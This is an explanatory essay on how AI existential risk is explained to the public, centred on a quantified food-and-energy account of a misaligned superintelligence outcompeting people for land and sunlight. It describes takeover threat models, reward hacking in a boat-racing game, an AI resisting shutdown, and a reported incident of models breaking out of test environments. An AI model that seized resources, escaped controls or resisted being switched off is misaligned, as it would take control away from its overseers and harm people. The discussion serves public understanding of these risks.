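# Explaining the Existential Risk of AI to the Public: Vivid and Technical Accounts, and the Case of Food and Energy

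## What communicators are trying to explain

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Extinction gets most of the attention, but a world where everyone survives and humans never again decide anything important would also count. Philosophers often call much the same thing "catastrophic risk". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini use that term for globally devastating harm and for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential.

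AI researchers, philosophers, campaigners, journalists and a few heads of AI companies have tried to explain this risk to people with no technical training. They differ on how likely it is, and they differ at least as much on how to talk about it. Most of them, though, work from something like the same short argument:

1. AI may become far more capable than people.
2. It may have goals that nobody intended.
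3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and with nobody in a position to interfere.
4. So people could lose what they need to live.

### What the steps mean

A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The word is slightly misleading because it suggests a giant brain. The argument for existential risk needs only a system that is very good at the kinds of task that bring power, such as developing weapons, playing the stock market or running a misinformation campaign. As Bales and colleagues point out, it doesn't depend on consciousness or personhood, or even on intelligence being a single quantity. They also describe how AI could gain power without any single superintelligent system. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of merely capable systems could cooperate. People could also hand power to AI, as an army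 might by letting it control drones.

A misaligned AI is a system whose goals differ from what its makers or users intend. Engineers can build one by accident because of how they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a standard method, engineers don't tell the system how to do a task. The system makes attempts, each attempt earns a reward signal, and the training process adjusts the system towards whatever earned more. One group of engineers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of racing. Other researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it learned to pick up shields as protection. When they moved it to a world with no monsters, it kept picking up shields. These mistakes are harmless, but the worry is that a system people can no longer correct could make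 the same kind of mistake.

"Goal" here means only that the system reliably steers towards some outcome. This leaves open whether the system consciously experiences having the goal.

The idea newcomers are least likely to know is that resources and survival help with almost any goal. An instrumental goal is one that someone holds because it serves another. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the everyday example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but people with very different ambitions all do it because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with their other goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. An AI that proves mathematical theorems could use money to buy computers and hire research assistants. It also has a reason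 to stay switched on, because it can't prove theorems when it is off.

The thesis covers a wide range of goals, but not every conceivable one. A system whose goal was to do nothing, for example, would have little use for money. Bostrom adds that in a world with several superintelligent agents, rivalry could change what it makes sense for each to acquire.

Communicators also have to explain why an acquisitive AI would leave people dead or powerless. Machines and people both need space, matter and energy, which are limited on Earth, and an AI with no particular concern for human beings would have no reason to leave them their share. People might also try to turn it off, which would give it a reason to kill or disempower them. The food-and-energy explanation is one way to describe the competition for resources to the public, in terms of farmland and sunlight.

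Researchers often state the risk as p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Nobody can measure this probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10% within the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures aren't directly comparable, though people quote them side by side, because Hubinger's covers only the next decade and Amodei's isn't specifically about extinction.

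Outsiders also hear the numbers differently. Axios noted that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something new. To everyone else it sounds like a terrible safety rating, and campaigners rely on that reading. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* asks readers whether they would board a test flight if the engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing.

### Why it is hard to get across

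People who warn about floods or bank failures can point to the last one, but those who warn about human extinction from AI have no past case to point to. The closest precedent emerged in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. These incidents make loss of control easier to picture, but they fall far short of extinction.

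Communicators often borrow precedents from elsewhere, but these are shaky. A favourite is the fate of other animals. PauseAI explains that people build over animals' habitats because they have other plans for the land, not because they hate the animals. The analogy is a good one within limits, but AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a counterexample. Elephants are much cleverer than beetles, yet it's hard to say that elephants have dominated beetles. Human power over other species may owe more to culture and accumulated know-how than to individual intelligence, in which case a cleverer "species" wouldn't automatically dominate.

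Communicators also have to explain that an AI might kill people without having anything against them. Bostrom quotes an illustration by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and one of the earliest people to warn of the danger. Old science-fiction magazines often had covers showing a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently never asked why a giant insect would, treating her attractiveness as a fact about her rather than about himself. People make the same sort of mistake when they assume that an AI would loathe humanity, or that it would grow kind and wise simply because it had grown clever. The second assumption is probably more tempting to educated people. Bostrom answers it with what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

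The argument also has many steps, each with its own critics, and a communicator who answers one critic has not answered the others. Some philosophers hold that a truly intelligent system would reflect on its goals and give up arbitrary ones. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that people can build very advanced AI without giving it goals of its own. Others accept that AI could have such goals but doubt that greater intelligence would beat every other kind of power.

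Disagreements about individual steps compound. If one person thinks each of the four steps is 90% likely, given the ones before it, their estimate for the whole argument is about 66%. Someone who gives each step 60% ends up at about 13%. Neither person's estimate for any single step is strange, but the first thinks disaster is more likely than not and the second thinks it is unlikely. The calculation is crude, since the argument above isn't the only route to catastrophe, but it shows how two sensible people can talk past each other.

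Finally, films had shown the public dangerous AI before communicators tried to explain the risk. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which the robots rise up and destroy their masters, and writers have retold that story ever since, most famously in the *Terminator* films. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which grew out of four workshops with more than 150 experts, attributes some of this to film as a medium. Films need bodies to show on screen and human dramas need characters, so the intelligent machine becomes a metal man. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) observes that in Japanese fiction the machine is more often a friend, like the pudgy cat Doraemon.

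*Scary Robots*, a survey of 1,078 people in Britain published by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal in 2019, asked respondents how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, while 42% described computers doing something like thinking. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. The survey predates the chatbots that most people now think of when they hear "AI", so the share who picture robots may well have fallen since.

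People in the field object to the films mostly because of the motives they give machines. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) distinguishes the malevolent machines of the films from the indifferent ones of the serious hypotheses. Malevolence fits how audiences remember Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, better than it fits the script, in which Skynet attacks because people are a threat to it. *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* reports that some writers consider this a decent picture of an instrumental goal.

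### The same claim, told twice

Framing is choosing which aspects of an issue to present, and in what words, without changing the underlying claim. The framing choice communicators disagree about most is whether to give a vivid or a technical account. A vivid account relies on concrete images, stories, analogies or named victims, while a technical account relies on defined terms, stated premises and qualified conclusions.

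In *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), Stephen Hawking answered a question from the public with a vivid account of how AI could harm people without malice. He said that people don't stamp on ants out of spite, but if they are in charge of a hydroelectric dam and there is an anthill in the valley to be flooded, it's "too bad for the ants". He warned that humanity should avoid ending up in the ants' position.

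The technical account of the same claim rests on three suppositions: an AI system is capable enough to prevail over human opposition, training has left it with a final goal that its designers did not intend and that gives no weight to human welfare, and resources people depend on would help it reach that goal. Such a system has an instrumental reason to take those resources, and if no safeguard or rival prevents it, the result may be an existential catastrophe. Specialists dispute how probable each supposition is.

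Almost anyone can repeat Hawking's version, and it explains why AI wouldn't need malice to harm people. But it doesn't indicate how likely the flood is, and it ignores that people, unlike the ants, design the thing that might harm them and might design it well. The technical version allows for that objection in its supposition about training. However, it contains no imagery, and a reader who stops after the first sentence learns nothing alarming.

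### From a conference talk to the news

The same person can give both a technical and a vivid account of AI risk. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out what became the instrumental convergence thesis in *The basic AI drives* (2008), a paper for a small conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis. He had ten minutes to present it and, according to the transcript in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), spent them on a robot that plays chess. He argued that unless its makers design it very carefully, the robot will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources so that it can play more chess. He said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

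Yudkowsky had already been writing about such machines for years. In 2003 he mentioned on a mailing list an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same example in a paper that year. In 2012 Bostrom named the convergence thesis and credited Omohundro with the pioneering work, but objected to his word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to general readers.

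For most of the public, the landmark was a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders at Meta did not sign. The statement was deliberately short. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. The brevity probably also helped attract so many signatories, because a sentence that gave no mechanism, date or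 probability left them very little to disagree with. It also left others to explain how AI could cause extinction.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares took the opposite course in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its conclusion outright. A year later the subject reached mass news when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 100 million views. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had been saying much the same since 2023. View counts are also a poor guide to salience, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about.

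Communicators now follow four broad approaches:

- Some state the conclusion bluntly and use stories and images to make it stick, on the view that people can't respond to a danger they can't picture.
- Others say only what they can defend, with the premises and the uncertainty left in, on the view that an overstated warning costs trust.
- A third group starts from present harms, meaning those that already occur or that people widely expect soon, such as job loss, deepfakes and danger to children, and works outwards from there.
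- Critics of the whole enterprise would drop the extinction framing, because they think it is wrong or because they think it draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now.

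## Explaining resource competition through food and energy

The word "resources" is abstract, and someone who hears that an AI would seek more resources probably thinks of money or minerals. The food-and-energy explanation is more concrete because it describes a powerful AI taking the land, sunlight and energy that people need to eat and live.

The best-known written version is Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which starts from Yudkowsky's much older line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The line is famous in the field, but its obvious weakness is that people are a poor source of atoms. All living people together weigh about 400 million tonnes, and miners dig up several times that in iron ore every year. A listener who takes the line literally will picture a machine breaking down corpses for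 material, and may reasonably wonder why an AI would do that.

Soares focuses on energy rather than atoms, in a post written as an argument with an imaginary sceptic. He argues that living things contain a lot of energy, which is why animals eat them, and that an AI could burn them to carry out its plans a little faster. The sceptic objects that there is far more energy elsewhere, so the AI might as well leave Earth alone. Soares answers that much of that energy is in the Sun, and that Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light. "It doesn't need to consume your personal biomass to kill you," he writes. The AI could also take energy from both the Sun and the forests, provided the forests hold more energy than collecting them uses.

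He also gives a reason unrelated to energy. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the first would have an incentive to prevent that.

Soares gives general audiences a much shorter version of this explanation. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

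### The argument step by step

People get their energy from food, and the energy in food comes from sunlight. A wheat plant uses light to make starch from water and air, and a person who eats the wheat burns the starch. Machines run on electricity, which also comes mostly from sunlight. Solar panels convert sunlight directly, wind blows because sunlight heats the air unevenly, and coal and gas are the remains of ancient living things that depended on sunlight to grow. Nuclear power is the main exception.

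Wheat and computers draw on much the same supply and often suit the same flat, sunny land. Fertiliser makers use natural gas as both fuel and raw material, so farms compete with gas-fired power stations even when they keep all their land. As long as people decide how to divide these resources, they can reserve enough for wheat. A misaligned superintelligence would have no use for wheat, but it could always use more computers.

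Listeners can make the comparison between food and electricity on their own. The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025) records a conversation between Soares and Nate Hagens, a podcast host who works on energy and ecology and called himself naive about AI. When Soares mentioned in passing that AIs never need to sleep or eat, Hagens corrected him, saying that they do need food, in the form of electricity.

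There are three ways in which this competition could kill people, and speakers often run them together:

- The AI takes the farmland and the power supply. Panels, mines and factories replace fields, and the pumps, tractors and fertiliser plants that remain lose their fuel.
- It uses up the sunlight, by catching it in space before it reaches Earth.
- It overheats the planet. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and that heat has to escape into space.

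They require very different amounts of growth, so it is worth putting numbers on them.

### One hectare, two uses

A hectare is the area of a square field 100 metres on each side. An average hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes of grain a year. A kilogram of grain contains about 3,400 kilocalories, so the field produces roughly 12 million kilocalories a year. Someone who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day needs about 900,000 a year, so the hectare could feed 13 people if they ate only wheat.

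The same field could instead be covered with solar panels. A solar farm in a reasonably sunny place produces about 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over nights, winters and clouds and allowing for the gaps between rows, so the hectare would produce about 100 kilowatts. Nvidia rates its H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, at up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. With enough batteries, the field would keep about 70 chips running day and night.

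The gap in energy is even wider than "13 people or 70 chips" suggests. Thirteen people consume about 1.6 kilowatts of food energy in total, so the panels deliver about 60 times as much usable energy as the grain. The grain provides so little because wheat stores less than a thousandth of the light that falls on the field.

Soares and Hagens compared a person, who runs on about 100 watts, like a large light bulb, with the training of a leading AI system, which takes as much electricity as a city. Soares concluded that AI has enormous room to become more efficient. A listener might find this reassuring, but greater efficiency would reduce an AI's need for land only if it wanted a fixed amount of thinking rather than as much as it could get. If an AI could think on as little power as a person, the hectare of panels would power a thousand such minds, and an AI that could always use more of them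 would want the field more than before.

At today's scale, though, we don't have to choose between using land for food and using it to power computers. Deserts get more sun than wheat fields and produce almost no food, so they are a better place to start building solar farms for computers. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland. Solar panels on all of it would produce around 160 terawatts (trillions of watts), eight times all the energy humanity now uses. Computers' energy use would have to grow a great deal before it required cropland.

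### How much growth it would take

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of about 20 terawatts. Earth receives about 5,474,000 exajoules of sunlight a year, reflects 30% of it and absorbs the rest. One per cent of the absorbed sunlight is about 38,000 exajoules a year, or 1,200 terawatts.

That is sixty times what humanity uses now, or just under six doublings, since six doublings would multiply it by 64. World energy use grew by 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. At that rate, six doublings would take about 190 years, compared with six years for an economy that doubled every year.

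The argument depends on the doubling time. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer for general readers, compares a misaligned superintelligence to a technological civilisation whose industry could double much faster than people are used to. A nuclear explosion is limited by its blast radius and a pandemic by antibodies, but this kind of growth would stop only when it ran out of matter and energy. In his conversation with Hagens, Soares described how it might begin. AI companies already talk about automated factories whose robots mine metal and build more factories. Once the factories can do this on their own, he said, the companies have in some sense created a self-sufficient species. Hagens objected that the human economy involves millions of specialised tasks and that replacing them all would take time. Soares agreed, but pointed out that computers run much faster than brains,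 and that humans themselves got from sticks to nuclear weapons.

Present trends are slower than that. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI at 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, growing at about 15% a year. The growth data cover data centres, and the 1.5% probably does too, so AI's own share would be smaller. Reaching 1,200 terawatts would take fourteen or fifteen doublings, or until about 2090 at that rate. In their simulation, solar and fusion power expand together, and panels cover the planet's land surface by about 2100. The model leaves out agriculture, so it doesn't show the effect on food supply. It also leaves out misaligned AI, and the expansion comes only from growing demand.

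This forecast is unreliable. It extrapolates a few years of growth over most of a century, which is a very strong assumption, and Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow the growth, including electricity prices, better efficiency and a shortage of training data. But the land figure is easy to check. At 10 watts per square metre, 1,200 terawatts of solar power would take about 120 million square kilometres, or four-fifths of all the land on Earth. Denser and better panels would reduce that area, perhaps by a factor of three or four, but one or two more doublings would cancel the reduction.

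### Waste heat

If the energy instead comes from nuclear fusion, or from collectors in space that beam it down, the fields survive, but the planet has extra heat to get rid of.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out the consequences from a simple energy balance. A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a planet needs to warm only a little to shed a lot more heat. If waste heat adds a fraction *f* to the sunlight that Earth absorbs, their equation for the warming reduces to

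ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + *f*)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is Earth's average surface temperature, 288 kelvin or about 15°C. Put in 1% for *f*, and the warming comes to 0.7°C.

The true figure would probably be higher. Balbi and Lingam call the equation's results underestimates because it leaves out further changes to the climate that the heating might set off. When they compared it with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions in 2100, the equation gave 0.36°C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44°C to 0.54°C. Spreading 1,200 terawatts over the whole surface of the Earth gives 2.4 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air currently trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, and today's waste heat comes to only 0.04.

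So 1% of absorbed sunlight would add about as much warming as the world has had so far. That would be bad for harvests but wouldn't come close to killing everyone, though a few more doublings would.

| Doublings of today's energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from the equation | Nearest danger threshold in Balbi and Lingam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1% | 0.8°C | None |
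| 9 | 8.5% | 5.9°C | Possible collapse of global biodiversity, at about 6°C |
| 10 | 17% | 11.5°C | Large areas too hot for humans and other placental mammals, at about 12°C |
| 12 | 68% | 40°C | Earth could lose much of its water, at about 42°C |

Only three doublings separate the first row from a possible mass extinction. At the historical growth rate, people would have about a century to notice and stop. With a doubling every year, they would have three years, and they would also have to be able to stop it.

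Ground-based solar power adds much less heat than the same amount of power from fusion or fossil fuels, because the panels mostly use light that Earth would have absorbed anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, it adds about 30% as much. An AI that ran on ground-based solar power would therefore take up more farmland but heat the planet less than one that ran on fusion, so a speaker who warns of both dangers together is largely describing alternatives.

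### Using up the sunlight

Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. To capture the rest, an AI could build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The essay *On Eating the Sun* (2025) uses the food metaphor from the AI's perspective. It calls the Sun "the most nutritious thing that's reasonably close", meaning that the Sun holds most of the nearby mass and energy that an AI could use to make computers.

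Whether the swarm harmed people would depend on how much of Earth's sunlight it blocked, and it wouldn't have to block much. By the same energy balance, losing a tenth of that sunlight would cool Earth by about 7°C, slightly more than the difference between today and the coldest part of the last ice age.

An AI capturing all of the Sun's output is the most extravagant version of the explanation, and a poor place to start with someone new to it. Today's energy use would have to double about 44 times to reach that level. This version is useful in an argument because it doesn't require the AI to have any interest in Earth. A sceptic who says "it would just go to space" still has to explain why sunlight would keep reaching Earth.

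### Checking the figure for burning the biosphere

Soares writes that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on that square metre. This is the only number in his post, and he says that he is giving it from memory and had not recalculated it for years.

He was about right. Ecologists estimate that living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land. That corresponds to about 1,100 billion tonnes of dry matter, which at 18 megajoules per kilogram would release about 20,000 exajoules, or about 130 megajoules per square metre of land. Sunlight at ground level averages around 16 megajoules per square metre per day, so the ratio is about eight. It would be several times higher in dense rainforest and roughly one in a ripe wheat field. Including the oceans lowers it to between two and three.

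But burning a forest provides energy only once, while a solar panel on the same land provides it every day. The forests' 20,000 exajoules would meet today's energy demand for about thirty years, but an AI economy running at 1,200 terawatts would use them up in six months. Soares has in mind an AI that values speed highly, because a faster start lets it reach more distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Such an AI might well burn the forests for six months of energy, though it could forgo them without losing much. It would lose far more by forgoing the land or the sunlight once its industry had grown large enough to need them.

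A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* asks Soares to talk in quantities, and guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The commenter still expects that an AI developing as fast as possible would "wreck the human habitat" and kill a lot of people incidentally. On this view, people would die because sparing them would slow the AI down.

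### What it gains and what it leaves out

This is a good way to explain the risk because it doesn't depend on malice or armed robots. Soares told Hagens that robots wouldn't have to come at anyone "with glowing red eyes" if they were busy mining and building factories. The explanation also uses familiar quantities, which helps because few people know what an instrumental goal is, while nearly everyone has paid an electricity bill and seen a housing estate built on a field.

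The resource competition argument seems to appeal especially to people who already worry about economic growth on a finite planet. Rollo, in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, writes for an organisation of ecological economists. He starts from the fact that humans and their livestock make up 95% of the mass of all mammals on Earth, and suggests that a superintelligence's need for materials and energy could push people to the margins, as people have done to other species. Rollo also sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which in June 2026 adopted a resolution for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across all mental tasks. By his account, Bloomington was the first city to do so.

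That audience may also draw the opposite conclusion, that energy shortages could protect people from AI. Hagens thought fragile supply chains might not keep the electricity flowing, and asked whether shortages could act as a natural guardrail. A reader of Rollo's article once hoped that the end of cheap energy would save everyone. Soares told Hagens he would happily take the extra time, but wouldn't count on shortages to last, because the human brain shows how little power thinking needs.

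Soares also told Hagens that the story of robots and factories "may sound more reasonable", but that another might be more realistic, in which an AI learns to write DNA and designs its own living things. He meant this second story only as an example of how surprising a very intelligent system could be. Choosing the story that is easier to tell is honest as long as the speaker says so, as Soares did. If the speaker doesn't, a listener who later decides that robot factories are implausible may dismiss the whole warning.

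A bigger problem is how much the short version takes for granted. "It will need the land your food grows on" leaves out two suppositions of the technical account, that the AI gives no weight to human welfare and that it can prevail over human opposition. (A company that wants a farm has to buy it, and a government can refuse permission.) It also depends on two more:

- The AI keeps wanting more. An AI that was content with one city's electricity could share a planet with people indefinitely.
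- It would lose something by growing around people, and isn't willing to bear the loss. Critics attack this premise by pointing to the resources of space, the gains from trade, an AI's dependence on human labour, and the possibility that it would be slightly kind.

Soares's post is more careful than the short version, because it limits its conclusion to an AI whose goals are unrelated to ours and that could achieve them better with more resources. People tend to drop those conditions when they repeat the argument in conversation. The premise about growth is probably the easiest to miss, because "it needs energy" sounds like a complete explanation. But a neighbour also needs energy and doesn't threaten our food supply, so the need alone doesn't establish the danger.

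### Sam Altman and the energy it takes to "train a human"

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defended the AI industry by comparing its electricity use with the food humans eat. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he dismissed the claim that ChatGPT uses gallons of water per query as "completely untrue, totally insane", but accepted that questions about energy were fair. He then said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", because it takes about 20 years of life, and all the food you eat in that time, before you get smart.

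The arithmetic is reasonable. Twenty years of food at 2,500 kilocalories a day contains about 21 megawatt-hours of energy. Altman preferred to compare the energy a trained AI and a grown person use to answer the same question, and he thought AI had probably already caught up on efficiency. In 2025 he had put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a human body uses in about twelve seconds. On those figures, the AI uses less energy whenever the person takes longer than that to answer. But the query figure predates OpenAI's later models, and a hard question can take far more energy than an easy one.

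Still, some listeners were appalled. The Irish Times column *Sam Altman's AI comments reveal a distinctly anti-human world view* called the argument in one sense fairly banal, as a defence of a useful technology's energy use, but found the framing disturbing. It asked what the point would be of giving resources to people, with their "exorbitant requirements" for food, water and housing, if AI turns those resources into useful work more efficiently.

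This is very close to the food-and-energy explanation, with investors and executives in place of a misaligned AI. The columnist objected to who would control the technology and its profits, but wasn't worried about extinction and thought even fears about the end of employment were overblown. The idea seems easy to grasp, since a writer with no interest in AI takeover went in a single column from food and electricity to people losing their share.

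A few laughs and one newspaper column are thin evidence about the public, but they show that the comparison can provoke opposite reactions, perhaps largely depending on the speaker's purpose. Altman compared the energy needs of people and machines in order to defend AI's energy use. Someone who makes the same comparison to warn that people could lose out to machines can expect a friendlier hearing, but should still avoid sounding as if a child were an inefficient computer.

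### Data centres as a reference point

Many listeners can already picture AI competing with people for resources, because they have seen it in the local news. In May 2026 Fortune ran a headline about nearly 50,000 residents around Lake Tahoe who had to find a new power source as their existing supplier sought to redirect its lines to data centres. OpenAI's complex at Abilene, Texas, covers 800 acres and was to take an initial 8 million gallons of city water to fill its cooling system. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an industry report that 56% of the world's data centres still use some form of evaporative cooling, a water-intensive method that Altman said ChatGPT's data centres had largely abandoned.

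A speaker can build on this. Someone whose electricity supplier has just found a more profitable customer already knows that machines and households can need the same resource, and that a household can lose out even if nobody wishes it harm.

But these disputes differ from the extinction argument. An article in The Nation (2025) attacks the three gas plants, built to run for 30 years, that will power Meta's data centre in Louisiana. It describes neighbours who die of heat and homes that nobody will insure. The harm there comes from carbon emissions, and the executives, utilities and officials responsible could decide differently, whereas the extinction argument concerns a system that none of them could overrule.

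Today's data centres also use far less land and energy than it would take to threaten human survival. The 800 acres at Abilene would feed about 4,200 people if they were average wheat land, which they aren't. Data centres use roughly a quarter of one per cent of the world's energy. Building more sites like Abilene could lead to human extinction only if the growth continued through many more doublings and people lost the power to stop it. Those are the premises in dispute, and a conflict over water rights in Texas is not evidence for them.

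A speaker who mixes the two claims, using "gallons per query" to make the extinction argument feel real, will lose credibility when a listener looks up the figure. The two problems also need different remedies. Clean power, closed-loop cooling and fair electricity prices would settle most of the neighbours' complaints about a data centre, but developers could still train a misaligned AI there.

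## The case for direct and vivid accounts

People who favour direct and vivid accounts make two recommendations. The first is that speakers who think AI could kill everyone should say so in those words. The second is that they should give people something to picture. A speaker can follow either recommendation without the other, since "this will probably kill us" gives people nothing to picture, and a gripping story can leave its author's opinion unclear.

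### Saying it outright

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has probably argued hardest for candour. Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit, and Soares is now its president. It worked mainly on technical research until about 2022, then turned to warning about the danger of AI.

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy aims to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. That goal calls for bluntness because lawmakers work by compromise. A lawmaker who sees AI as a promising industry with some risks will give up half of a safety bill to win votes for the other half, and a shutdown would not work if it were weakened that way. So MIRI expects strong enough laws only if lawmakers come to believe that the technology would kill everyone, "including their children".

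MIRI gives two other reasons for being direct. The first is that hardly anyone speaks for the candid position, because many groups already take a diplomatic approach and, according to MIRI, many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but give the public a "watered-down version". The second is that MIRI thinks audiences are tired of political messaging and "know when they're being manipulated". MIRI accepts that some people will discount what it says or stop inviting it, and hopes to keep a reputation for candor in return.

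Soares took the argument further in MIRI's 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. His main example of a softened message is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for strong regulation. The bill started out mild, the legislature weakened it further before passing it, and the governor vetoed it.

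Soares thinks politicians never understood that the bill was about extinction. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would set America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said that it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Listeners infer the problem from the proposed remedy, so if someone asks for annual reports, they assume that annual reports can solve it. A campaigner who wins support this way may find that the same supporters oppose anything stronger than reports. Soares adds that "people can often tell when you're being fishy," and that the mismatch between the danger and the remedy makes them suspicious, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports.

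The reasoning is plausible, but the example is weak evidence for it. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been even milder. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views. Also, Cruz and Vance were talking about regulation in general, and neither could vote on a California bill.

Soares offers more evidence for his claim that people respond well to bluntness. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years. Soares also reports that he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals with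 advance copies of their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

Those who commented had at least agreed to look at the book, and most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised it privately, but none of them would do so in public. Still, the praise is decent evidence that the blunt version doesn't repel everyone in Washington, though many of Soares's colleagues had assumed it would.

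Soares also thinks that speakers cause some of the dismissal themselves. Someone who mentions extinction with visible embarrassment teaches the listener that it is embarrassing to believe. He recommends treating it as a serious and widely shared concern, and pointing to the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies who share it. But a speaker who treats the conclusion as obvious will sound arrogant to people who don't find it obvious. Soares accepts that arrogance causes a backlash, and says that he uses "cowardice" to refer to a message's content rather than its tone.

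Candid accounts of AI risk will differ with the speaker's beliefs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95% to 99%, and gives his own estimate as below 25%. He observes that moderates and MIRI are both sincere, and that each side also thinks its own message is better public relations. That coincidence is a reason to distrust both claims about public relations. And because both sides are sincere, candour alone is no reason to prefer blunt accounts to qualified ones. If Alexander told an audience that AI was going to kill them, he would be misreporting his opinion. If he followed Soares's advice, he would say that disaster is unlikely but far too likely to ignore, which is close to a technical account.

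### A book with its conclusion in the title

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed the strategy very closely. Its thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI (2025) repeated the passage in an appeal to donors, along with the next sentence, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

The book's title leaves out the conditions about techniques and understanding. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a fairly sympathetic review, objects that the book keeps switching between the claim with these conditions and the claim without them. The difference matters because, on the conditional claim, the danger might pass if researchers learned to control AI before anyone built a superintelligence. A six-word title is too short to include the conditions, but far more people will see it than read the book.

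The first of the book's three parts makes the argument, the second tells a story in which an AI kills everyone, and the third proposes an international ban. The introduction distinguishes "hard calls" from "easy calls". Predicting tomorrow's lottery numbers is a hard call, but predicting that your ticket won't win is an easy one. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is similarly easy to predict that AI would defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk considers this passage one of the book's strongest.

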